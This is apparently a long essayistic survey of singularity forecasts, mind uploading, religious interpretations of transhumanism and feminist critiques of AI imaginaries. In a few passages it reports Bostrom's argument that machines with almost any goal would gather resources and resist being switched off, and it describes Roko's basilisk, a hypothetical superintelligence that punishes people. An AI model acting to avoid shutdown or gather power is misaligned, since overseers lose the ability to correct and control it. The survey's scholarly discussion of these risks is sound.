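Taken literally, the strong version means that nobody can have evidence for any claim about what follows the singularity. The forecasts that people will live for ever and that machines will kill them are then equally unsupported, as is Vinge's own prediction that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. So nobody can consistently use the strong version against only the forecasts they dislike. Someone who calls fears of extinction silly because the future is unknowable is treating ignorance of how likely extinction is as evidence that it is unlikely.

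Bostrom pointed out that if nobody can anticipate what present actions will lead to, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well. Vinge did not behave as though the future was that unpredictable. When Hanson asked him to rebuke the fans who scolded others for speculating, he answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the change came slowly it was "a matter of life and death that we do so". His answer makes sense only if some guesses are better than others.

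Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* includes inherent unpredictability in its definition of the singularity but still calls for urgent action. It argues that one can expect profound changes without knowing which ones, which is consistent with that definition. But it also says that once superintelligence has emerged, humans will probably no longer control what happens. This is a forecast about who will be in control, so making it means giving up the strong version of the claim that nobody can see past the singularity.

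The weak version counts only against detailed stories, such as how a machine will defeat ageing or by what trick it will escape. It still allows forecasts of results if there are grounds for them. Bostrom offered such grounds in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that machines with almost any final goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, much as a chess player with almost any plan wants to keep the queen. This supports a worry about ruin but not a full forecast of it, because a machine that wants resources might also want people to flourish. A forecast of paradise has to assume that it does. Vinge's wall does not hide the fact that both forecasts depend on what developers manage to make the machine want while they can still change it.

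## The promise of escaping death, and its reading as religion

The most hopeful forecast for life after the singularity is that people alive today need never die. It usually depends on mind uploading, the proposed copying or transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Nobody can do this, but people in the AI industry talk about it as if it were close. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) cites an AI researcher who attended a recent Silicon Valley dinner. The researcher recalled the host telling guests that theirs was the last generation that would have to think about having children biologically, because people could simply upload their minds instead.

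Krüger, a scholar of religion, divides the people who promise an escape from death into two groups. Transhumanists want to improve human beings and lengthen their lives, so they discuss diets, artificial limbs and freezing the dead until doctors can revive them. A smaller group, whom he calls technological posthumanists, expect machines to take over evolution, with human immortality as a welcome side effect. He puts Moravec, Kurzweil, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Frank Tipler in this second group, and several of their ideas resemble those of a Catholic priest.

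### Teilhard de Chardin's Omega Point

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955) was a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who tried to fit evolution into Christianity. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death, he argued that matter tends to become ever more complex and that consciousness increases with complexity. With human beings, he argued, evolution moves from bodies into thought. As people fill the earth and communicate more, their minds form a thinking layer around it, which he called the noosphere. He expected this layer to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, where humanity would join with God. In 1949 he suggested that a worldwide network of machines would help minds unite.

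Teilhard believed that Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself, which makes it very different from a machine that engineers build. He also thought that people would unite through love, and that each person would become more distinct in the process.

The biologist Julian Huxley, an atheist and a friend of Teilhard's, described a similar universe without God. Farman (2022) notes in *Transhumanism* that Huxley's 1957 essay of the same name begins with the cosmos. Huxley wrote that the universe was becoming conscious of itself in a few human beings, whose task was to help it realise its possibilities.

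Tipler made a mathematical case for God in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that the universe would one day collapse. By then, life would have spread everywhere, and it would use the energy of the collapse to compute faster and faster. It could fit infinitely many computations into the finite time that remained, just as von Foerster's population formula fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time. Life would seem endless to those living it, and there would be enough computing power to simulate everyone who had ever lived. Tipler called this final state the Omega Point and identified it with God.

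The prediction that the universe will collapse can be tested by observation, unlike most theological claims. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts strongly against a collapse.

### Moravec's operation

Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who popularised freezing the dead, had already mentioned storing personalities in electronic data banks in 1972, and he took the idea from science fiction. Krüger credits Moravec with being the first scientist to describe how it might be done. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book *Mind Children* (1988), explains why he wanted it. A long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to superintelligent machines describe their discoveries "in baby-talk". Genetic engineering would not help enough, because neurons switch less than a thousand times a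 second. A brain in a robot body would still be a human brain. So Moravec looked for a way to get the mind out of the brain:

1. A robot surgeon opens the patient's skull and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The patient stays awake.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, recording their chemistry and the signals between neurons. Using this record and a thorough understanding of the brain's design, the surgeon writes a program that imitates the layer.
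3. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until the outputs match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes replace the tissue's signals with the program's. The patient presses and releases it until satisfied that nothing feels different.
5. The surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.
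6. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand and the body dies. After a moment of darkness, the patient wakes up in a new body.

Pressing the button can expose a faulty program, but it cannot show that a perfect one feels anything. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the tissue would have sent, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whether or not any experience has been lost.

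Moravec expected the patient's new life to become strange quite quickly. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster would soon be bored, so one of the first changes would be to make boredom set in later. People could travel between planets as laser signals, keep back-up copies in case of accidents, and run several versions of themselves at once. They could also merge their memories with other people's. In the long run they would "remember mostly other people's experiences", and life, death and identity would lose their present meaning. Although the procedure is meant to save an individual, the civilisation he describes at the end of the article has hardly any individuals.

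In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec tells readers that they may treat his proposals as thought experiments, but that he regards them as real and highly desirable possibilities.

Moravec based his forecast of the necessary hardware on the retina. About a million nerve fibres leave it, and each carries about ten results a second. Computer-vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to produce each such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume. Moravec multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gives ten trillion instructions a second. Computing had become a thousand times cheaper every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach this speed in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

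Cheap computing is the best-supported part of Moravec's forecast. Supercomputers passed ten trillion calculations a second by 2002, well ahead of his schedule, and home computers with good graphics cards have since done the same. Uploading has not kept pace, because it also needs the scan and the understanding in step 2, and computing was never its hardest part. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring map leaves out much of what determines how each neuron behaves.

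### Why a copy may not be you

Suppose a scanner reads your brain without harming it, and a computer runs the result. The copy remembers your childhood and believes it is you. But you are still sitting in the scanner, and if you die there, the copy's survival will not help you. Now suppose the scan destroys your brain as it reads it. The copy is the same as before, so it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn the copy into you. The computer could also run two copies. If each were you, they would have to be the same person as each other, and they are plainly two people.

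Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern, which persists while the body replaces its atoms, as a river persists while its water changes. But a pattern, apparently unlike a person, can exist in two places at once, and Kurzweil admits that a copy made during his lifetime would be someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued instead that identity is not what matters in survival, and that being destroyed and replaced by an exact copy is about as good as ordinary survival. Anyone who accepts this can welcome uploading, but no longer claims that the same person escapes death.

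Moravec's operation avoids some of these difficulties because it is gradual, and the patient never loses consciousness or meets a double. Restoring a person from a back-up lacks this continuity. If an accident destroys the machine, a technician loads an old recording into a blank computer, which raises the same problem as the destructive scan. A patient who trusts the operation because it is gradual therefore has no reason to trust the back-up. Yet Moravec's claim that permanent death would be highly unlikely depends on back-ups, since any single machine can be destroyed.

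Some theologians reject the idea that a mind can be separated from its body. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe an essay by Victoria Lorrimar that uses research on embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body. This objection is as much scientific as religious. It doesn't rule out uploading, because a computer could also simulate a body, but the simulation would have to be much larger.

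### Kurzweil's six epochs

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, places the escape from death within a history of the universe. He divides it into six epochs, according to where the most complex patterns of information are found:

| Epoch | Kurzweil's name for it | Where the information is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physics and Chemistry | Atoms and molecules |
| 2 | Biology and DNA | Genes |
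| 3 | Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4 | Technology | Hardware and software |
| 5 | The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence | People combined with machines |
| 6 | The Universe Wakes Up | Matter and energy everywhere |

Kurzweil places the singularity in the fifth epoch, when he expects people to be able to live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living for ever. In the sixth, he expects intelligence to spread out from the earth and rearrange matter into the best possible computers, at a speed that depends on whether anything can travel faster than light. Cole-Turner (2012) emphasises in *The Singularity and the Rapture* that even this is not the end. Kurzweil does not expect infinite intelligence within one universe, but he imagines that our descendants might create new universes and spread into those.

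Kurzweil calls the sixth epoch the destiny of the universe. The first four epochs summarise past events, and the fifth is a forecast from trends in computing. Those trends don't imply a destiny. The historian Michael Bess compares Kurzweil with Hegel and Teilhard, and says that visions of this kind are "inescapably metaphysical" (Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*). That seems right about the sixth epoch, but it is less fair to the fifth, which has a stated date and so can be checked.

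The likeness to Teilhard may also be shallower than it looks. The theologian Marius Dorobantu argues that in Kurzweil's scheme humanity is a midwife to a better kind of mind and then has nothing left to do (Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*). In the Christian accounts he compares with it, humanity has a quite different role in the cosmos. Kurzweil would reply that people merge with the machines, so the result is still human, but Dorobantu thinks the hybrids would not be human at all.

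### Midgley and Noble on salvation

The British philosopher Mary Midgley was among the first to examine such ideas as a kind of faith. *Science as Salvation* (1992) is based on lectures she gave in Edinburgh in 1990, long before Kurzweil's book. Her targets included J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined brains living on in machines; the physicist Freeman Dyson; and a book by Tipler and the cosmologist John Barrow that ends with life in control of all matter. She observed that eminent scientists were putting prophecies about the distant future into popular science books, which gave the prophecies scientific authority without experimental support.

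Midgley thought that everyone needs a myth, in the sense of some large picture of the world and their place in it, and that such pictures guide scientists too. She objected to passing one off as a scientific result, and she disliked the content of this one, which treats the body and the earth as things to leave behind. Her first objection is strongest against Tipler's Omega Point and Kurzweil's sixth epoch, and much weaker against the claim that machines will soon do AI research better than people, which researchers can test.

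The historian David Noble made a claim about the past. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he argued that technology and Christianity in the West have been entangled for a thousand years. Early Christians mostly thought that practical crafts had nothing to do with salvation. From the ninth century, beginning with the philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, some writers treated the crafts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that the Fall had cost humanity both its innocence and its command over nature, and that religion could repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. Noble followed this hope through to nuclear weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI, whose researchers he thought had inherited the wish to free the mind from the body. (He also connected it with the exclusion of women.)

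Noble's quotations show that many inventors and their patrons thought about technology in religious terms, but not that religion drove the technology, since the same people also wanted to win wars and make money. Countries without much Christian history have taken up the same machines just as eagerly.

Scholars are now applying his thesis to chatbots. In *Digital intervention*, the introduction to a recent Immanent Frame forum on AI and religion, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen ask what the singularity is, if not "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". One possible answer is Good's intelligence explosion. His argument includes no messiah, and its strength does not depend on the Book of Revelation.

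### Geraci's comparison with the apocalypses

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the most detailed case. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, lists three marks of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and finds all of them in popular books on robotics and AI: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and new bodies to live in it. Geraci, in *Apocalyptic AI*, the 2010 book with the same main title, added interviews with roboticists and with users of the online world Second Life. The full comparison has four points:

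| | Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Divided world | Good against evil, the present age against the age to come | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | The righteous suffer under their oppressors | Brains learn slowly and bodies die |
| New world | God creates a new heaven and earth | Computation spreads through the universe |
| New bodies | The dead rise in glorified, imperishable bodies | Minds live on in machines |

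Geraci also sees a similarity in the order of events. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on earth for a thousand years before the final destruction and the new creation. In the robotics books, technology makes a paradise on earth before machines replace biological life.

The last two rows of the table are the closest matches, and the second row is much weaker. Two of Geraci's texts, *4 Ezra* and *2 Baruch*, date from after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in the year 70, and they ask why God allowed it. Moravec is frustrated by his slow neurons, but nobody has wronged him. Calling both "alienation" hides the question of justice, which mattered most to the ancient writers.

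Krüger notes that the posthumanists offer immortality to everyone, whereas in Jewish and Christian tradition salvation depends on how God judges a person's conduct. The nearest Christian equivalent he finds is the Universalists' 1803 declaration that God would restore the whole human family to holiness and happiness. Kurzweil grew up as a Unitarian, but Krüger warns against reading too much into this, because other writers reached the same conclusion without that upbringing.

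Syed Mustafa Ali, another contributor to the 2019 symposium, objected that Geraci's account ignores race and colonialism. Geraci and Robinson call this objection a "powerful remonstrance".

Cole-Turner, a theologian, compared Kurzweil's ideas with those in a more recent text, Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Lindsey told American evangelicals that Jesus would soon lift believers into the sky, an event known as the rapture. Seven years of chaos would follow, then a thousand years of peace. Finally, Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and put them back together to make a new universe. Lindsey and Kurzweil both believe that huge changes will come within a generation, in stages that people can know in advance. Kurzweil also discusses a suggestion that advanced civilisations might create a new universe and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture.

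Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about almost everything else. Lindsey's God exists from the beginning and needs no help, and human technology only makes matters worse. In Kurzweil's book, technology produces a godlike intelligence at the end. Lindsey counted about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948, so his deadline passed around 1988. Cole-Turner notes that the first Christians also expected the dead to rise within a few decades, and that when such a date passes, believers usually revise the details and keep their faith.

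### What Singler and O'Gieblyn found

While most of these scholars compared texts, the anthropologist Beth Singler observed people. Her first case was a two-day conference on transhumanism that a student philosophical society organised at a British university in March 2016. She took part as a newcomer and has kept the speakers and location anonymous. About 60 people came, mostly young white men studying philosophy or science, with roughly four men to every woman. One speaker called for people to phase out all suffering by altering human biology, and told the audience that writing journal articles was not enough. Discussion turned to a future among the stars in which the earth was disposable. Singler remarked to one group that their search for an ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like talk about God, which they strongly denied.

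Her second case was LessWrong, the internet forum that Yudkowsky founded, where she mostly read without posting. In 2010 a user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. It could punish even the dead by tormenting simulated copies of them. Only people who had heard the argument would have anything to fear, so reading it was supposedly dangerous. Yudkowsky banned the subject, writing that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. Some members said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school. The threat and the promise of uploading both depend on the premise that you should regard what happens to a copy of you as happening to you.

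Singler concluded that anxiety lies behind the hope at the conference and the despair on the forum, and that both move people to act. Her description is valuable, but she set out to study fear and anxiety and chose an episode famous for frightening people. Two cases without a comparison group can't show that transhumanists are more anxious than, say, climate campaigners.

Meghan O'Gieblyn describes feeling the same appeal in *God in the Machine* (2017). She had studied at a Bible school that taught that God reveals his truth in successive stages of history, ending in a kingdom on earth. She left and stopped believing. In 2006, while she was working nights as a cocktail waitress in Chicago, a bartender lent her Kurzweil's earlier book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil also divided history into stages and promised a transformation soon, but without God. She carried the book everywhere,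 and before long she was searching her old study Bible for signs of the coming technology and wondering whether she could pray to beings outside a simulated universe.

O'Gieblyn thinks transhumanism uses science to restore the hopes that science had destroyed. She also noticed that transhumanists repeat old religious arguments without knowing it. Early Christians argued over whether the body would rise or only the soul, and transhumanists now argue over whether a person uploaded without a body would really survive.

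Her story is good evidence of how the idea can attract someone who has lost a religion, but she is one person. A 2016 survey of LessWrong users, cited by Singler, gives some idea of how common her background might be. Of those who answered, 84.2% held no religious views, but only 29.9% came from families without a religion. If the same people answered both questions, more than half had given up a family faith. That fits O'Gieblyn's account, but many non-believers in Western countries have religious parents, so the figure means little without a comparison to other non-believers of the same age.

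### The charge that belief is faith

In 2012, the logicians and AI researchers Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued that belief in the singularity is irrational. They began with the miracles of Christianity, which are important, unseen and distant in time. Belief in such an event, they said, needs either a proof from premises that are certain or strong evidence from experience. Some believers in miracles have neither and rely on faith alone, which philosophers call fideism. The three writers put believers in the singularity in the same group.

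They mainly challenged Chalmers's first premise, that there will be human-level AI. They argued that if human minds can do things no ordinary computer can, such as finish an infinite number of steps, then ordinary computers will never match people. Nobody has proved that human minds can't do such things, so the premise is not certain. They did not conclude that the singularity won't happen.

The argument shows that the premise is uncertain, but so is every forecast about technology. The critics' case depends almost entirely on its other half, the claim that there was no good evidence from experience either. Vinge replied in the same volume that proof is not much use outside mathematics, and that a sensible planner considers several scenarios and watches for signs of each. Michael Anissimov, a writer who supported the singularity hypothesis, answered that there was no reason to think brains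 do anything a computer can't. Krüger, who is not a believer himself, cites the critics' work as an example of criticism that can be undifferentiated and polemical.

The evidence has also changed since 2012, when it was reasonable to say that human-level AI rested on little more than hope. Bringsjord and his colleagues proposed their own milestone, that a machine should write a program when given a simple function in mathematical notation, and machines now do this routinely. It would be hard to make the same claim about human-level AI now, although someone could still make it about uploading, for which there is much less evidence. Bringsjord and his colleagues deliberately left uploading out of their argument, so they directed the charge of faith at the part of the singularity that has withstood it best.

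### Likeness, descent and truth

A forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The idea sounded like Genesis, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, disliked its religious overtones. Most physicists came to accept a hot, dense beginning after radio astronomers detected its leftover radiation in the 1960s.

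In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci argues that the parallels call the forecasts into question, since "no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true". This is a reasonable argument, because a type of prediction that always fails deserves little trust. But it only works if the singularity belongs with religious prophecies and not with forecasts about technology, some of which have come true. Geraci acknowledges that Kurzweil and Moravec point to actual machines and past trends, which the author of Revelation did not. Once there is direct evidence about a technology, it should count for more than the genre of the book that predicted it.

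The idea may descend from Christianity, but people everywhere fear death, so writers could also have arrived at similar promises independently. The abstract of Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) calls belief in transcendent computers and uploading "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". This influence is clear in Tipler, who took the name and much of the content of his theory from Teilhard, but less clear in the others. Huxley, usually cited as the link between Teilhard and transhumanism, had been writing about progress in evolution for decades before the two men met in 1946.

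Krüger also finds a precursor in the Enlightenment. French writers of the eighteenth century taught that each generation gains from the knowledge and mistakes of the last, and Edward Gibbon thought that progress began infinitely slowly and then gathered speed. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, two centuries later, is recognisably the same idea. Krüger adds that the Enlightenment doctrine may itself owe something to Christian expectations.

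Karl Löwith held in 1949 that the modern belief in progress is Christian hope in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that the two have different structures, because in Christian teaching about the end of the world God breaks into history from outside, while progress comes from people's own work within it. The singularity has features of both, since human work produces it, but what follows is supposed to be as complete a break as the Last Judgment.

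In his doctoral dissertation, *Transhumanism*, Sherbert (2024) avoids the question of who influenced whom by adopting Jacques Derrida's view that a secularised idea "remains religious". On this view, transhumanism is a "religion without religion". But Sherbert applies the same view to democracy, tolerance and freedom. If all of these are religious, calling the singularity religious tells us very little about it. Sherbert makes the useful practical point that believers who regard a future event as certain may accept harm to people now for the sake of it. He says he is not judging whether the forecasts are feasible.

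The comparison with religion is most useful for explaining how people respond to the idea. It accounts for the appeal to someone like O'Gieblyn, who missed the story more than she missed God. It also helps explain the urgency. Krüger points out that believers in progress, then and now, expect the benefits within their own lifetimes and expect those who commit themselves to share in them, which gives people two reasons to join. The comparison also explains a moral tone that would be odd in a technical forecast. The young Yudkowsky wrote that he was working "to save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world".

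The comparison with religion explains other things badly. If fear of death produced the forecasts, people should become more committed to them as they age. Kurzweil did, but Krüger reports that Moravec and Minsky became more cautious about when human-level AI would arrive. The comparison also fits opposite beliefs equally well. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom*, a podcast of June 2026, found religious language among people who expect AI to defeat death and among people who expect it to end civilisation. Apocalyptic beliefs can include either outcome, so calling beliefs about AI apocalyptic doesn't help predict which one a person will expect, or which is right.

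### The label and the people who wear it

Most of the people concerned reject the label. In his 1999 principles, Yudkowsky insisted on a sharp distinction between the singularity and religion. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that his views came from studying trends in technology, not from looking for a replacement for traditional faith.

Kurzweil's own words lend some support to reading the singularity as religion. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes learning of it as "a progressive awakening". In *The Six Epochs*, he defines a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life, so accepting the forecast is not enough. In a passage that Cannon (2014) quotes, Kurzweil says that "we need a new religion". He explains that the old religions existed largely to make sense of death, when people could do little else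 about it. He says the new one has no God yet, but will have one when intelligence fills the universe and wakes it up. Kurzweil can want to build a religion on his forecast and still consistently say that he reached it by studying technology, because the religion concerns what people should do with the forecast, not the evidence for it.

Some religious believers don't object to the forecast. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011, updated May 2026), Lincoln Cannon, who helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association, argues that the singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with one. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor, told O'Gieblyn in an interview that technology has a part in God's redemption of the world, and that the first disciples expected eternal life on earth.

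The Vatican disagrees in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two of its departments published in January 2025. The note describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person, body and soul. It says that people who put something they have made in the place of God commit idolatry, and that AI may tempt them more than the old idols did because those idols could not speak.

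## Gendered readings of godlike machine minds

The god that scholars of religion find in the singularity is nearly always a bodiless mind. Feminist critics have asked who would want such a mind. Some trace its appeal to an old ideal of masculine reason, and others to male engineers' wish to create life without women. The philosopher Stephen Cave attributes the fear of superintelligence to people who are used to ruling because they think themselves clever. Other critics object to what the forecasts leave out, such as bodies, care and the differences between people. These answers rest on different evidence, so disproving one does not disprove the others.

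### The all-seeing mind

In the 1988 essay "Situated Knowledges", the historian of science Donna Haraway attacked "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", her term for the way scientists often write as though they had no body, location or interests. She argued that this pose was mostly open to white men, because other people's sex or race counted as a source of bias. She also rejected relativism, the idea that every view is as good as any other, as another god trick, since the relativist too claims to stand nowhere in particular. She thought people get closer to objectivity by saying where they stand and answering to people who see things from elsewhere.

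The communication scholar Sue Curry Jansen finds the same ideal of detachment in AI. *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* (Jansen, 2022) reprints a 2002 essay with a new introduction. She describes scientists who imagine looking at the world "through God's eyes or through the eyes of an astronaut", and quotes Descartes's claim that he could exist without his body. In the tradition she describes, men could claim this detachment, while women counted as part of nature.

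That tradition is real, but it was never only masculine. In 1673 François Poulain de la Barre, an early feminist and follower of Descartes, argued that women were men's equals because the mind has no sex. His argument relied on the same separation of mind from body that Jansen blames.

Haraway's point is more useful when applied to actual machines. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan tested a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, computed from the words that appear near it in a huge collection of web text. Female names were closer to words about family, and male names closer to words about careers, much as in psychological tests of people. A machine that learns from human writing therefore starts with a partial view, which gives reason to doubt that a superintelligence would be neutral. This barely weakens Good's argument, because a mind with a partial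 view can still outthink people, just as people have partial views and still outthink chimpanzees.

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles asks how anyone came to think that a mind could do without its body. Her book *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) begins with Moravec's robot surgeon, which struck her as a nightmare. Part of her answer is a formula. In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined the information in a message by the probabilities p of the different messages that someone might have sent:

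H = −Σ p log₂ p

A toss of a fair coin has two equally likely outcomes, so it carries one bit of information. Shannon deliberately left out of his formula what the coin is made of and what the result means to someone who has bet on it, because a telephone engineer only needs to know how much traffic a line must carry. Hayles argues that researchers at a series of conferences between 1946 and 1953 extended this approach from telephone lines to brains, and that a convenient omission became a belief that information can be separated from its material, and that a mind can be too if it is information.

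Hayles is right that the formula doesn't prove this. But mind uploading does not require information to exist without matter, because Moravec's patient moves into a computer, which is as physical as a brain. Her history shows that people accepted the idea for a bad reason, but there may still be a good one. The more serious worry, raised by embodied cognition, is that a copy without a body might not think or feel like the original.

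The psychologist Steven Pinker draws nearly the opposite lesson. He calls AI an "existence proof" that knowledge and reason do not depend on "miraculous powers of neural tissue", and describes knowledge as patterns in matter or energy. He and Hayles agree that knowledge needs a physical medium, but disagree about how much the choice of medium matters. The evidence since 1999 favours Pinker on reasoning, since machines with nothing like a human body now do a good part of the AI research at Anthropic. There is hardly any evidence either way on whether feeling depends on the medium.

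### Making minds without women

Noble's *The Religion of Technology* includes an appendix on gender called "A Masculine Millennium". The churchmen who first hoped to undo the Fall through the practical arts lived among men, and they wanted to recover the perfection Adam had before Eve existed. That vision of paradise had little place for women, and Noble thought that engineers had inherited it along with the hope of undoing the Fall.

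Jansen covers the period after the Second World War. She studied what she calls paratexts, the manifestos and interviews in which AI researchers explained their work to funders and the public, and found images of birth almost everywhere. Moravec told a newspaper that "the things we are building are our children". The AI researcher Roger Schank said he had always wanted to make a mind. According to the folklore of the field, Marvin Minsky, John von Neumann and several others claimed descent from Rabbi Loew of Prague, who in legend brought a man of clay, the Golem, to life. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who became a fierce critic of AI, accused some of his colleagues of "uterus envy".

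Jansen also describes how these men lived. Before personal computers, a university typically used its mainframe for administration and teaching by day and left it to graduate students at night. The keenest students ate and slept in the building. She compares this way of life to a vow of celibacy and links it to Noble's earlier book about the clerical culture of science, *A World Without Women*. Many women had programmed computers during the war, but very few were in these laboratories.

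The quotations are vivid, but Jansen doesn't count how often researchers used such images or other ones. Many come from two books of the 1980s whose writers went looking for striking talk. The image of a child isn't specifically male, since women also call a project their baby, and a father can be proud of his children without envying their mother. One could test the idea by comparing how male and female researchers describe the same work, but Jansen notes that the women in the field had not yet issued any manifestos. She also supplies a rival explanation. The Pentagon paid for American AI research during the Cold War, and its reasons for doing so explain the field's growth at least as well as a wish to give birth does.

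Some of the evidence from the beginnings of AI is weaker than it looks. *Gender and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name and proposed "a 2 month, 10 man study". The researchers usually listed as attending were all men. But in 1955 "man" was also an ordinary unit of labour, as in "man-hours", so the wording is weak evidence of anyone's fantasies.

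#### A century of film scientists

The evidence about fiction is better. The fullest study, *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023), examined how often women appear as the makers of AI in the 142 most influential films about AI from 1920 to 2020. Of these films, 86 showed at least one AI researcher. Nine of the 116 researchers shown (8%) were women, compared with 22% of real AI professionals.

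The nine include Susan Calvin in *I, Robot*, a female emoji in *The Emoji Movie*, and Frau Farbissina, a villain's assistant in *Austin Powers*. Cave and colleagues add that the women are usually of low status and likely to die. The men are often Frankenstein figures bent on creating new life, as in *Metropolis*, *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and *Ex Machina*. A man and a woman co-directed one of the 142 films, and the Wachowskis, who are transgender women, directed four.

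The comparison with real life is somewhat unfair, because the 22% is a recent figure and the films cover a hundred years. Still, nine out of 116 is so few that a fairer comparison would probably not change the result much. The study shows that filmmakers like the story of a man who makes a mind by himself, but it does not show whether that story influences anyone in a laboratory. In the University of Cambridge's account of the research, Cave says that technologists such as Elon Musk have deliberately copied "genius" characters like Iron Man. That suggests some influence on how they present themselves, though not on what they build.

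### People who are used to ruling

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) begins his explanation of why people fear superintelligence with Aristotle, who argued that those who reason well are natural masters and those who reason badly are natural slaves. Aristotle put men above women and humans above animals on the same grounds. Cave thinks this argument lost influence in the Christian centuries, when piety and inherited right mattered more, and returned when Europeans wanted to justify taking other people's land. In the twentieth century, people began to measure intelligence as IQ, and the measure's most influential American promoters were eugenicists.

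Cave claims that "intelligence" is a thick concept, the philosophers' term for a word that both describes and evaluates, as "brave" does. In an earlier essay, *Intelligence*, he writes that to call someone intelligent is also to pass "a judgment on what they are permitted to do". He takes no side on the science of intelligence testing.

Someone who has absorbed this history will expect a cleverer machine to take charge. The people at the top of the old ranking have the most to lose. Cave writes that they can either hand their position to the machine or give up the belief that justified it. People who already live under others' rule might worry less about a new ruler. He thinks this helps explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in 2016, the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men.

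Some of the early literature fits Cave's account well. Butler, writing from a sheep farm in a British colony, predicted that machines would rule and that people would become to them what horses and dogs are to people. H. G. Wells compared the Martian invasion in *The War of the Worlds* with what Europeans had done to the Tasmanians.

The idea that fear of superintelligence comes from having ruled by intellect is less good at explaining who is afraid now. Kurzweil and Moravec belong to the group that should be most frightened, yet they looked forward to superintelligence. Affluent white men were also the loudest voices on AI's benefits in 2016, so their prominence among the worriers may only reflect who got to speak about AI. When Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, against 29% of people with a high-school education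 or less. Support was 47% among men and 35% among women. People can support AI in general and still fear superintelligence, but this pattern would be unlikely if the fear came from having ruled by intellect.

Pinker, who is not a follower of feminist theory, made a similar diagnosis in 2015. He wrote that stories of AI taking over "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes that intelligence alone will make a machine want to dominate. But it does not apply to Bostrom's argument, because a machine could gather resources and avoid being switched off without pride, rivalry or any interest in rank.

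A reader could also accept all of Cave's history and become more worried. By his account, Europeans used their technology to conquer peoples who lacked it, then cited the technology as proof of their right to do so. The claimed right was ideology, but the conquests were real, so a person who fears a more capable machine because of them is reasoning from evidence.

Cave makes a stronger point about what intelligence can do. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave replies that for most of history people would have thought this plainly false. Even Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, thought achievement also needed zeal and hard work, and the psychologist Ian Deary points out that intelligence tests don't measure wisdom, leadership or altruism. Someone who believes intelligence produced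 all the benefits of civilization will expect more of it to bring any further benefit, including an end to disease and poverty. Cave's objection therefore applies directly to the forecasts, and its strength doesn't depend on who makes it. It resembles Chollet's argument that ability depends on surroundings as well as on brains. Defenders can answer that a superintelligence, as they define it, would also be better at persuading, planning and persevering, but they then need to argue that all of these abilities will improve together.

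### Bodies, care and difference

Amy DeBaets, who works on theology and bioethics, criticised singularitarians in "Rapture of the Geeks" (2015) for treating the body as something to escape. She regards dependence on other people and the need for care as part of a good life, and a future without them as a loss. Kurzweil would say that nobody has to give them up. Forecasts cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what people should want.

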